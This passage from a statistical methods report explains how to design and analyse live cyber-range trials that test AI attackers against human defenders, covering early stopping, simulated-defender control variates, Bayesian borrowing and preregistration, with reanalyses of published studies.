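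Each match also has to finish, and referees have to score it, before the next one starts. Wojton and colleagues warn that scoring can take longer than the gap between tests. At an exercise where forty teams play at once, no matches are left to cancel by the time the first result arrives. If several matches are under way when the score crosses a boundary, their results still belong in the report. In such cases, Pocock suggested doing an ordinary analysis of all the final data and noting that a stopping rule was used.

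When matches run one at a time, later teams can also hear the results of earlier ones. Pocock warned that doctors who see interim results may lose interest or treat patients differently, and recommended that a small committee keep those results secret. Defenders who hear that an attacker has beaten five teams in a row may likewise prepare differently from those who played first, so an assessor should withhold the running score from later teams and from the attacker's operators.

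### Estimates after an early stop

A trial that stops because A is doing well tends to overstate A's success rate. With the capped version of Wald's test and a true rate of 50%, A's observed success rate averages 54% over all trials. In the trials that conclude in favour of 50%, it averages 63%, compared with 54% in the corresponding trials under the fixed plan. The shortest trials exaggerate most, since a trial that stops after four straight wins has an observed rate of 100%.

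Ordinary confidence intervals do not account for the stopping rule. After four wins in four matches, the exact interval runs from 40% to 100%, whereas the confidence sequence has a lower limit of 32%. An assessor who stops early should report the confidence sequence or an interval computed for the stopping rule used. If the main purpose is to estimate a rate, a fixed number of matches is usually better.

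### Choosing the next opponent

An assessor who has seen the results so far may want to send a winning attacker against a stronger team, or pick the team that would be most informative. Choosing teams this way can invalidate a test of the attacker's average success rate. Suppose attacker A has a 40% chance against each of three teams and no chance against three others, for an average of 20%. An assessor who keeps choosing teams similar to those A has already beaten will see a success rate near 40%. The simplest protection is to draw the order of the teams at random before the first match and write it down with the stopping rule.

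Paired comparisons give the assessor more freedom in choosing teams. If A and B are equally good against every team, each split result is equally likely to favour either attacker, whichever team the assessor picks next. The test therefore keeps its error rate, as long as the assessor still randomises which attacker goes first. But the estimated difference between A and B applies to the mix of teams the assessor chose. For instance, choosing mostly teams of medium strength produces more split results and leads to a decision sooner, but gives little information about how the attackers compare against the best defenders.

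## Combining simulated-defender runs with live matches

Early stopping saves matches mainly when one attacker is far stronger than another. To measure smaller differences with the same number of live matches, an assessor can add runs against a simulated defender, which need no people. The assessor can't treat these runs as live matches, because an attacker that beats the software 70% of the time may do better or worse against people. However, the assessor can use a few live matches to estimate the gap between simulated and live win rates, then correct the simulated average.

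### Correcting the simulated average

Suppose attacker A plays ten live matches, each under its own conditions, such as the network and the starting access. The assessor also runs A against a simulated defender once under each of these ten sets of conditions. A wins four of the live matches and six of the simulated runs, including all four under the conditions where it won live. The assessor then runs A against the simulated defender under 100 more sets of conditions from the same population, and A wins 70 of those runs.

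The estimate of A's live success rate is 70% plus the average live-minus-simulated difference of −20 points (40% − 60%), or 50%. Starting from the live rate of 40% gives the same result. A won 60% of the matched runs but 70% of the others, so the ten live matches probably had harder conditions than usual, and the live rate should go up by 10 points.

Let $Y_i$ be the result of live match $i$, $F_i$ the result of its matched run, and $\bar F_N$ the average of the $N$ other simulated runs. The estimator is

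$$\hat\theta=\bar F_N+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(Y_i-F_i).$$

If the software is too easy to beat, it raises $\bar F_N$ and the matched $F_i$ equally, so the error cancels on average. The two parts come from separate runs, so their variances add to $\text{Var}(Y-F)/n+\sigma_F^2/N$. In the example, the ten differences have a variance of 0.16, and the total is $0.16/10+0.21/100=0.018$. The live matches alone would give $0.24/10=0.024$. Ten live matches combined with the simulated runs are therefore about as precise as 13 live matches alone.

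The assessor can also apply only part of the correction, using a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda(\bar F_N-\bar F_n),$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\bar F_n$ are the averages of the live matches and the matched runs. A weight of 1 gives the first estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between live and matched results, the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2-2\lambda\rho\sigma_Y\sigma_F+\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{n}+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma_F^2}{N}.$$

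Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the best weight and the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\rho\,\sigma_Y}{\sigma_F(1+n/N)},\qquad \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}\right).$$

With unlimited simulated runs, the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and live results. An estimate from $n$ live matches is then as precise as one from $n/(1-\rho^2)$ live matches without simulation. Ten matches are equivalent to about twenty at a correlation of 0.7 and about eleven at 0.3.

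This method has several names. Researchers who run computer simulations call $F$ a control variate. Machine-learning researchers call the estimator prediction-powered inference when the weight is 1, and PPI++ when they estimate the weight from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians had equivalent estimators decades earlier.

Simulated runs also cost money. If an AI defender costs as much to run as the attacker, for which the median is \$168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, each simulated run costs \$336. Ten matched runs and 100 others then cost about \$37,000. At a correlation of 0.7, they replace eight live matches, which would cost \$66,000 at the earlier price of \$8,168 each. At a correlation of 0.3, they replace less than one.

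### How well software could predict a live match

In the hypothetical trial, a correlation of 0.7 is out of reach because luck, which no simulator can predict, accounts for 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25. A simulated defender on the same network can predict how hard that network is, but not how good a particular human team is. Networks account for only 0.03 of the variance, so even perfect predictions of network difficulty would give a squared correlation of 0.12. Ten live matches, each with its own team and network, would then give as precise an estimate as 11.4 matches without simulated runs. Software that also reproduced each team's strengths and weaknesses would raise the squared correlation to 0.36 and the equivalent number of matches to 15.6.

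Simulation could help more when the live trial has only two networks. In the trial with six teams, the networks account for 0.015 of the estimate's total variance of 0.037. If simulated runs on many other networks predicted network difficulty perfectly, the standard error would fall from 0.191 to 0.147. But someone would have to build those networks, and small variations on one network may not be enough. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports that randomly removing some of three machines before each session had no significant effect on any defender's results.

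The simulated defender should also follow the same rules as the human defenders. An AI defender that makes every server unreachable, as one did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, would stop attackers on both easy and hard networks, so its runs would not help predict the results of live matches.

### Estimating the weight from ten matches

The best weight depends on the correlation, which the assessor usually has to estimate from the same few live matches. If the true correlation is zero, the best weight is zero, but the estimated weight will almost never be exactly zero, so the correction adds noise. Mani and colleagues found that, for normally distributed results and unlimited simulated runs, a correction with an estimated weight reduces the variance only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of live matches. The threshold is 0.35 for ten live matches and 0.5 for six.

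Cross-fitting avoids using the same matches both to estimate the weight and to apply it. The analyst estimates the weight from half of the matches, applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This removes a bias but makes each weight less accurate. The threshold rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, which is 0.58 for ten matches and 1 for six, so cross-fitting can't help with six matches.

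The table gives the number of live matches that ten corrected matches are worth. It assumes that live and simulated results vary equally.

| Correlation | Best weight, if known | Weight fixed at 1 | Weight fixed at 0.5 | Weight estimated from all ten | Weight from cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
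| 0.7 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 11.3 |
| 0.9 | 52.6 | 50.0 | 28.6 | 25.6 | 15.6 |

A weight of 0.5, chosen in advance, does better than an estimated weight at every correlation in the table except zero. It is a sensible default for a dozen matches. If the assessor averages many simulated runs for each live match, the simulated results vary less and the best weight is higher.

Estimating the weight also makes the interval too narrow. The usual variance formula treats the estimated weight as known, so the corrected interval is always narrower than the live-only one, even when the corrected estimate is less accurate. When Mani and colleagues tested the method on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from 20 measurements contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting had better coverage, but it needed about 20 measurements before its estimates were more accurate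 than those from the measurements alone.

One safeguard is to drop the simulation when the correlation isn't clearly different from zero, as *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does when training robots. With ten matched pairs, the observed correlation would have to exceed 0.63 to keep the simulation, so this rule would often discard a useful simulator. Arawjo considers an AI judge worth using at a squared correlation of 0.4 or more and too poor below 0.2, but ten pairs are too few to distinguish those values reliably.

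Poker researchers have used control variates to measure AI players against people, since human players' time is expensive and the cards add a lot of luck. Their method, *AIVAT* (2016), estimates how much each player gained from luck and subtracts it, which can reduce the number of hands needed tenfold. The poker program Pluribus lost money in one experiment against five people at a time, but the corrected results showed that it was the stronger player.

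The correction relies on a function that estimates the value of each position. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* that tuning this function after the games can produce misleading results. Using the Pluribus data, they made every player appear to win at more than twenty times a rate that players consider immense. With other settings, they obtained overwhelming statistical evidence both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. An assessor who adjusts the simulated defender after seeing the live results could do the same by accident, so the software and the weight should both be final before the first live match.

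### Robots and imperfect simulators

Robotics provides the best evidence of how much this method saves in practice. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box. They built a digital copy of each object, ran the same control program in simulation, and added simulated trials with other objects. They scored each trial from 0 to 1.

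| Experiment, with 60 real trials | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program trained on one object | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General program, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General program, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the third experiment, the robot's average score was 0.98, which left almost no variation to predict, so subtracting the simulated scores only added noise. An AI attacker that nearly always wins or nearly always loses would cause the same problem.

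The savings are smaller than the variances suggest. In the first experiment, the differences have about half the variance of the real scores, so 60 trials should be as informative as about 115. The actual saving of 25% makes them as informative as about 80. The researchers used intervals that are valid for any number of trials and any pattern of scores, which probably removed much of the gain. They also tested a control-variate method with narrower intervals, but in some settings its coverage fell below the stated level as they added simulated trials.

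Single real trials rarely correlate strongly with single simulated ones, because luck affects both. Badithela and colleagues therefore averaged 20 simulated trials, from slightly different starting positions, for each real one. An assessor could likewise run the attacker several times against the simulated defender for each live match and average the results.

The method also requires the matched and additional conditions to come from the same population. In the second experiment, simulated scores averaged 0.82 on the matched objects and 0.77 on the additional ones, which came from a different collection. The correction therefore lowers the estimate of real performance from 0.83 to 0.78. If the additional objects were harder than the kinds of object the researchers cared about, the correction introduces an error. The same error can occur in cyber ranges if the networks used only for simulation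 are simpler than the live ones.

Later robotics work has extended the approach. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same correction in a test of fine manipulation. *X4Val* (2026) trains a model to predict real results when matched pairs don't exist, for example because the real trials used an older version of the robot's program. Assessors who have live results only for an earlier AI attacker similarly lack matched pairs.

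### Bayesian borrowing

Bayesian methods can use simulated results as a prior for the live success rate. The simplest is the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the simulated data to a power $a_0$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 ignores the simulation and a value of 1 counts each simulated run as a live match. If the attacker wins $s_0$ of $n_0$ simulated runs and $s$ of $n$ live matches, and every rate was equally plausible at the start, the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters

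$$1+a_0s_0+s\quad\text{and}\quad 1+a_0(n_0-s_0)+(n-s).$$

If each simulated run has weight $a_0$, then $n_0$ simulated runs count as about $a_0n_0$ live matches. Suppose attacker A wins 140 of 200 simulated runs and 4 of 10 live matches. With $a_0=0.1$, the simulated runs count as 20 live matches, and A's estimated live success rate is 59%. With $a_0=1$, the estimate is 68%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 74%, although A won only 40% of its live matches.

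Unlike the live-minus-simulated correction, the power prior doesn't remove a steady bias in the simulator. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, warn that careless borrowing causes bias and false positives. Suppose A's true live success rate is 50%, and the assessor claims that it is higher whenever the posterior probability of that exceeds 95%. With ten live matches and no borrowing, the assessor makes this false claim 5.5% of the time. With the simulation counted as 20 matches, the rate rises to 38%. If the simulated defender is better than people at stopping attacks, the bias instead makes a dangerous attacker look safe.

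Chen and colleagues review priors that borrow less from the earlier data when it conflicts with the new results. The normalized power prior treats $a_0$ as unknown and estimates it along with the success rate. A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior based on the earlier data with a vague one, and the new results change the weight on each. The mixture prior in the table starts with equal weights on a uniform prior and on the power prior that counts as 20 matches.

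| A's live wins in ten | Live matches alone | Power prior | Mixture prior | Final weight on the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 67% | 69% | 68% | 71% |
| 4 | 42% | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% | 17% | 2% |

The mixture gives the simulation almost no weight when A wins only one of the ten live matches. But when A wins four, which is 30 percentage points below the simulated rate, the simulation's weight falls only from 50% to 41%. Ten matches can reveal a large conflict between the simulated and live results but not a moderate one, which is still enough to mislead. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) argues that this kind of mixture makes an analysis more robust to conflict but doesn't really adapt how much it borrows.

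A commensurate prior is a normal distribution for the live log-odds of success, centred on the simulated log-odds, with precision $\tau$ (one divided by the variance). Chen and colleagues describe a default prior for $\tau$ with two parts, one close to 200 and one mostly below 3. If A wins 70% of its simulated runs, the live rate has a 95% probability of being between 67% and 73% when $\tau=200$, and between 25% and 94% when $\tau=1$. The live results are supposed to determine which part applies. But with one simulator and one overall success rate from each source, $\tau$ has to be estimated from a single difference, so the result depends mostly on the prior for $\tau$.

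Drug regulators accept borrowing when they have reason to think the two sources are alike. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) gives the example of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections. The main trial's analysis included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. For two diabetes drugs, reviewers allowed the analysis for children to borrow data from adults after concluding that the disease works similarly in both. Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) stresses that sponsors must justify the priors used for borrowing and work out the design's error rates beforehand.

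Replacing a human team with software is a bigger change than moving from one drug trial to another. Until someone has compared human and simulated defenders on many networks, the live-minus-simulated correction is safer because it doesn't assume that the software performs like people.

### The Swedish cyber-range study

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, a Swedish study of September 2026, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues had people and software defend the same network against the same attackers. They used Crate, a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines and imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. It either followed the fastest route to the payroll server (the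 guided strategy) or chose targets more randomly, with more kinds of attack available (the exploratory strategy).

Defenders could shut down a machine or cut it off from the rest of the network. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, a defender's penalty was the sum of the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine that Lore controlled, the availability rating of each machine the defender had shut down, and half the availability rating of each machine it had cut off.

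The researchers recorded 134 sessions, about 30 for each of four automated defenders. One defender did nothing, one reacted to every alert, and two learned by trial and error in a simulator. One of those two also trained with false alerts. Five people experienced in analysing logs did the same task, three against the guided strategy and two against the exploratory one. They used a monitoring dashboard and a simple web form for the two permitted actions.

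Simulated employees sent emails and opened files in all the human sessions, so the table includes only the automated sessions that also had simulated employees. Lower costs are better.

| Defender | Exploratory: attack cost | Exploratory: defence cost | Exploratory: total | Guided: attack cost | Guided: defence cost | Guided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
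| Reacts to every alert | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Trained in simulation | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

All the automated defenders had higher total costs against the exploratory strategy than against the guided one, while the human averages were almost equal. People's main advantage was ignoring false alerts. Against the guided strategy, all three active programs limited the attack better than people did, but they shut down or cut off so many machines that their total costs were two to four times as high.

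Against the guided strategy, doing nothing incurred about the same penalty as human defence, because Lore took few valuable machines and the scoring penalised every defensive action heavily. The three people had penalties of 2,372, 2,999 and 3,497, and only one of them beat doing nothing. The ranking also depends on how the scoring weighs attacks against disruption. If attack penalties counted 10% more, people would on average have matched doing nothing. The program trained with false alerts would match doing nothing only if attack penalties counted 3.4 times as much.

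Each of the five people had a lower, and therefore better, score than every active program's average against the same strategy. If the five were a random sample of similar operators, the exact 95% interval for the share who would beat those averages runs from 48% to 100%. The two who faced the exploratory strategy scored 2,617 and 3,133, far below the score for doing nothing. These results give good reason to think that experienced people would defend this network better than these programs, at least under this scoring.

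It provides much less evidence that people cope equally well with both strategies, because different people faced each strategy. The difference between the two human averages is 81, with a 95% interval of about ±1,470, so human costs could be about 1,400 higher against the exploratory strategy. The five people also worked alone, chose between two permitted actions, and faced an automated attacker, so the results may not apply to a full team facing an AI attacker.

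The live-minus-simulated correction requires software whose results rise and fall with those of human defenders, even if it defends less well than they do. Suppose an assessor had only the three human sessions against the guided strategy and used the best active program to predict human costs against the exploratory one. The program's cost was 2,785 higher against the exploratory strategy. Adding that to the human cost of 2,956 against the guided strategy gives a prediction of 5,741, about twice the 2,875 that the other two people averaged. Assuming no change would have given 2,956, which is within 3% of the actual figure. This is only one comparison, but it counts against using these programs as substitutes for people.

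Technical faults could also distort a match between software attackers and defenders without anyone noticing. For several rounds, Lore malfunctioned and barely attacked, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They found the fault only when a defender that did nothing scored very well. From then on, they began each day with a session that had no defender, to confirm that Lore still worked. The same check before a live match would take little effort and could save a human team a day's work. The machine where Lore started also had no monitoring software throughout the study, so no defender could see or remove Lore there.

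Testing whether a simulated defender can replace human defenders would require running both many times under the same conditions. Even if the true correlation between simulated and live results were 0.7, the study would need about 64 matched pairs to have 80% power to show that the correlation exceeds 0.5. At \$8,168 per live match, the live matches would cost more than \$500,000, so the study would make sense only if many later trials could use the same simulated defender.

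## Preregistration and flexible analysis in small exercises

An assessor can fix the simulated defender and its weight before the first live match, but often leaves other choices open until the results are known. With about a dozen matches, changing how one or two of them count can determine whether a result is significant. Preregistration means writing these choices down before collecting data, in a document whose date other people can check.

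### Choices left open after the last match

Take the 18-match plan for showing that attacker A wins more than half its matches, which requires 13 wins. Suppose that A wins 12. If nobody wrote the rules down, the assessor can still settle several questions in A's favour:

- **What counts as an intrusion?** It could mean copying the marked file, or controlling any internal machine.
- **Does partial success count?** In one lost match, A opened the file but didn't get it out of the network. Counting that as a success gives 13 wins.
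- **Which matches are void?** In two other lost matches, part of the range crashed for a while. Leaving them out gives 12 wins in 16, which is significant ($p$ = 3.8%).
- **Which attacker configuration is reported?** The operators may have tried two sets of instructions.
- **Which model is fitted?** A test that counts matches and one that counts teams can disagree.

Each answer may be reasonable by itself. The table gives the chance of a false positive if A's true win rate is 50% and the assessor uses this freedom whenever it helps. It assumes that A's losses always include one near miss and two matches with a technical fault.

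| What the assessor can decide afterwards | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Whether one near miss counts as a success | 11.9% |
| Whether to void up to two losses | 11.9% |
| Both of these | 24% |
| Both, and which of two configurations to report (18 matches each) | 42% |

If an assessor runs $k$ independent analyses at the 5% level and no effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^k$. For ten analyses, this is about 40%. Analyses of the same matches use overlapping data, so the chance is usually lower, but it can still be far above 5%.

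The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of analyses. With ten analyses, each must reach 0.5%, which raises the pass mark from 13 wins to 15. If A's true win rate is 80%, power falls from 87% to 50%. The correction also requires a count of the analyses, which an assessor who chooses informally while looking at the results doesn't have. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, considered this kind of adjustment alongside preregistration, sensitivity analyses and giving up tests with fixed error rates.

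People usually refer to an AI attacker by the name of its model, so the choice of configuration is easy to overlook. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) points out that an agent's score also reflects its tools, instructions, stopping rule and budget, and recommends stating the target quantity and the decision rule with each close ranking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that the program connecting a model to its tools can change the score enough that readers credit the model with a difference caused by the program, and suggests running at least one alternative program. Testing an alternative in a live trial would take more matches, so the assessor should usually choose one configuration beforehand and limit the claim to it.

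### How ordinary choices produce false positives

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with 20 people per group and no real effect to measure how often four common freedoms in collecting and analyzing data produce false positives. Testing two related outcomes and their average gave a false positive 9.5% of the time. Adding ten people per group after a nonsignificant result gave 7.7%, adjusting for gender when it helped gave 11.7%, and dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Using all four together gave a false positive 60.7% of the time.

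They also used such freedoms in a real experiment to "show" that listening to a song can make people younger, which is impossible. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song ($p$ = 4.0%). The first version of the report described 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the father's age. The full version disclosed that there had been 34 students, three songs and many other measures, and that the researchers had checked the results after about every ten participants. Without the adjustment for the father's age, the $p$-value was 33%.

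As a remedy, they proposed that researchers report every measure and condition, and that those who exclude observations or adjust for a variable also report the result without that change. They asked for at least 20 observations per group unless collecting data is very expensive, an exception that would usually apply to live matches. They did not accept Bayesian methods as a solution, because researchers must also choose a prior. In the seven-team example, that choice changed the answer.

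An assessor who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that a $p$-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. Suppose A does well on the first network and badly on the second, and the assessor then drops the second because it had an unusual firewall. If the results had been reversed, the assessor might have found an equally good reason to drop the first. The assessor runs one test either way, but has two chances of a significant result.

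Gelman and Loken compared two studies of the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One study compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both found significant results, and one of the teams defended its choice of days as standard practice in the field.

AI experiments offer even more of these choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just been shown, a human bias called anchoring. The study varied the model, the instructions, the question, the treatment of outliers and other details to get 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong drift towards the number to strong drift away from it. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the human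 bias and presented them as evidence that the finding was robust.

### Rechecking an attack-and-defence contest

*Cybersecurity AI*, an October 2025 study of 23 matches between AI teams, reports the result of every match, so others can repeat the analysis. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team ran one agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. All four agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

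Over the 46 team results, defenders patched at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases and attackers gained initial access in 28.3% ($p$ = 1.9%). Under stricter definitions of defence, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% (patching a weakness and keeping all services available) and 15.2% (also keeping every intruder out). Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. But the 95% interval for the difference between 23.9% and 28.3% runs from 14 percentage points in favour of defence to 22 in favour of attack, so the study doesn't show that the two sides were equally good.

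The researchers wrote that they had finished the analysis plan before collecting data, but cited no public registration. Their stated hypothesis compares initial access with patching, so the p-value of 1.9% comes from the main test. Readers can't check whether the two stricter definitions were also in the plan. If all three comparisons had equal standing, the Bonferroni threshold would be 1.7%, and the main result would narrowly miss it.

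The study also breaks the results down by fifteen types of weakness and attack. It labels this analysis exploratory and warns about the small samples, but still concludes that the agents "excel" at some techniques and struggle with database attacks. The agents failed in all four database attempts, which gives an exact 95% upper limit of 60% on their success rate.

Independence is a bigger problem. Fisher's test treated the 46 access results and 46 patching results as 92 unrelated observations, although each team supplied one of each, and the two teams in a match shared a machine. The researchers called this choice conservative and expected a paired analysis to strengthen their finding. Whether it does depends on what one treats as the independent unit:

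| Independent unit | Number | Test | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single result | 92 | Fisher's exact test | 1.9% |
| Team in one match | 46 | McNemar's exact test | 1.7% |
| Match | 23 | Randomisation test | 4.9% |
| Machine | 19 | Randomisation test | 13% |

Pairing each team's two results strengthens the finding slightly, as the researchers expected. But in 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a weakness or neither did, so the second team added less information than an independent one would. Four machines also appeared twice. Patching outnumbered access by 12 cases, and three of those four machines account for 11 of them. Averaging the two matches on each repeated machine, instead of adding them, raises the last $p$-value to 23%.

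The match is a reasonable unit of analysis for these 19 machines, but generalizing to similar machines requires using the machine as the unit. The evidence that AI agents patch more often than they break in is therefore borderline for the machines in the study and weak for others. People also redirected agents during some matches, and a written protocol would have specified whether to count those matches.

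### Planned and exploratory results in a biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) separated its planned results from later ones much more clearly. In this trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a biology laboratory. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

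The registered primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, with a one-sided $p$-value of 76%. The trial had little power because the researchers had planned for much higher completion rates, 40.4% and 18.8%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

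Hong and colleagues then fitted Bayesian models to the results of all five tasks and labelled this analysis post hoc. Their preferred model estimates that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose it from four models based on how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and also published the other models' estimates. In a further exploratory analysis, they divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21. These results are a good reason to test for a modest benefit in a new trial, but they don't make the primary result positive.

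The researchers also recorded two changes to their plan. They had registered a large-sample test but replaced it with Fisher's exact test because so few people succeeded. They also cut the virus required in one task to a fifth of the original amount, because they had supplied too little material. They made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't choose the version that favoured one group.

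Even here, the researchers go further than the planned analysis when they conclude in the discussion that AI improved performance in growing cells. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others succeeded, with a $p$-value of 5.9%. The $p$-value falls to 2.5% only among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Growing cells was also one of four secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing several. Because the paper includes the registered analysis, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice of participants.

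### A protocol for a live trial

A protocol for the 18-match trial could fit on two pages, but its wording has to be exact enough for two people to reach the same answer from the same logs.

1. **Target quantity.** The probability that attacker A copies the marked file within eight hours, averaged over teams like the 18 taking part, on one named network. An appendix lists how the assessor recruited the teams, the exact model version, its tools, its full instructions and its token limit.
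2. **Outcome.** A succeeds if a complete copy of the file reaches a machine outside the network before time runs out. The referee reports footholds separately, and they never count towards the pass mark.
3. **Void-match rule.** A match is void only if a fault that neither side caused stops play for more than 30 minutes. Someone who doesn't know how the attack was going makes this decision, and a new team replays the match. If A's own software crashes, A gets no extra time.
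4. **Stopping rule.** The trial ends after 18 valid matches, or at boundaries written out in full.
5. **Primary model.** The assessor uses a one-sided exact binomial test at the 5% level, which A passes with 13 wins, and reports the exact 95% interval whatever the result.
6. **Sensitivity analyses.** The assessor repeats the test with void matches counted as wins, then as losses, and with footholds counted as successes, and publishes every version.

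The void-match rule matters even when no people are defending, as the infrastructure fault that stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run on Zero Energy shows.

The protocol should also include a history of pilot runs. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many sets of instructions they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. An assessor may spend weeks trying configurations on undefended networks, where it is easy to do many runs, before choosing one for the live matches. This is sensible if the live matches are new and the claim is about the chosen configuration. Readers still need the history to judge whether the result would hold for an attacker with less preparation.

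The sensitivity analyses for a comparison of two attackers could cover every reasonable combination of outcome, exclusions and model. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis. Four exact tests of the six-team table (McNemar's test on the first network, McNemar's test on both networks, the conditional Rasch test and the sign test across teams) gave $p$-values from 3.1% to 12.5%. Reporting all four shows that the evidence for A is close to the 5% threshold and depends on the assumptions.

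The four tests all use the same matches, so counting how many are significant would not be a valid test. The assessor can instead swap the labels A and B within teams in all 64 possible ways, rerun the four tests each time and record the smallest $p$-value. This smallest value is 3.1% or less in 4 of the 64 arrangements, so the corrected $p$-value for the whole set is 6.3%.

Some details can't be public before the trial. Defenders could use a description of the planted weaknesses to prepare, and the attacker's instructions might help criminals. The assessor can publish the target quantity, number of matches and test, and seal the rest:

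1. Put the full protocol in one file and add a long random string, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents.
2. Compute the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. Publish the hash with a date on a public registry, and give a copy of the file to an outside party.
4. After the trial, release the file to the public or to cleared reviewers, who recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

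A matching hash proves that the file existed on that date and that nobody has changed it since. An assessor could still seal ten different protocols and reveal only the one that best suited the results, so the registry entry should state how many sealed files the trial has, and the outside party should confirm the number.

Hong and colleagues took a similar precaution with random assignment. An independent statistician generated the groups using a public stream of random numbers from NIST, the US standards agency. The times of the draws were registered in advance, so anyone can repeat them, and nobody could have rerun them until they gave a convenient result. An assessor could set the order of defender teams in the same way.

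### Improvisation during an exercise

Organisers may object that a live exercise never follows a plan. Software fails, teams arrive short of people, and operators find unexpected problems. At the April 2026 student final, for example, Qweary rewrote the AI agents' instructions overnight.

A protocol can permit such changes. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers disclose and justify, and her template allows staged plans, with rules such as making the questions harder if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An assessor could likewise write that if A refuses to act in either of two rehearsals, the operators may revise its instructions once before the first match.

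The assessor can log each unforeseen change, recording when it was made, why, who decided on it and what that person knew about the results. The assessor then publishes the result with and without the affected matches. This works well for changes made before anyone knew the score. If the operators change the AI attacker because it is losing, the revised attacker is a new system, and its later matches belong in a separate, exploratory analysis, however carefully the operators logged the change.

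Preregistration does not prevent a determined assessor from exploring first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can always lie, but argues that a dated record and published logs make lying riskier. Such a lie is also harder to hide with live matches, because dozens of defenders know when they played.

Gelman and Loken wrote that preregistration hardly seemed possible for most of their own projects, because their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. They recommended analysing all the relevant comparisons together in a hierarchical model, but warned that the results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons. This warning applies to live trials with six teams, which provide few comparisons.

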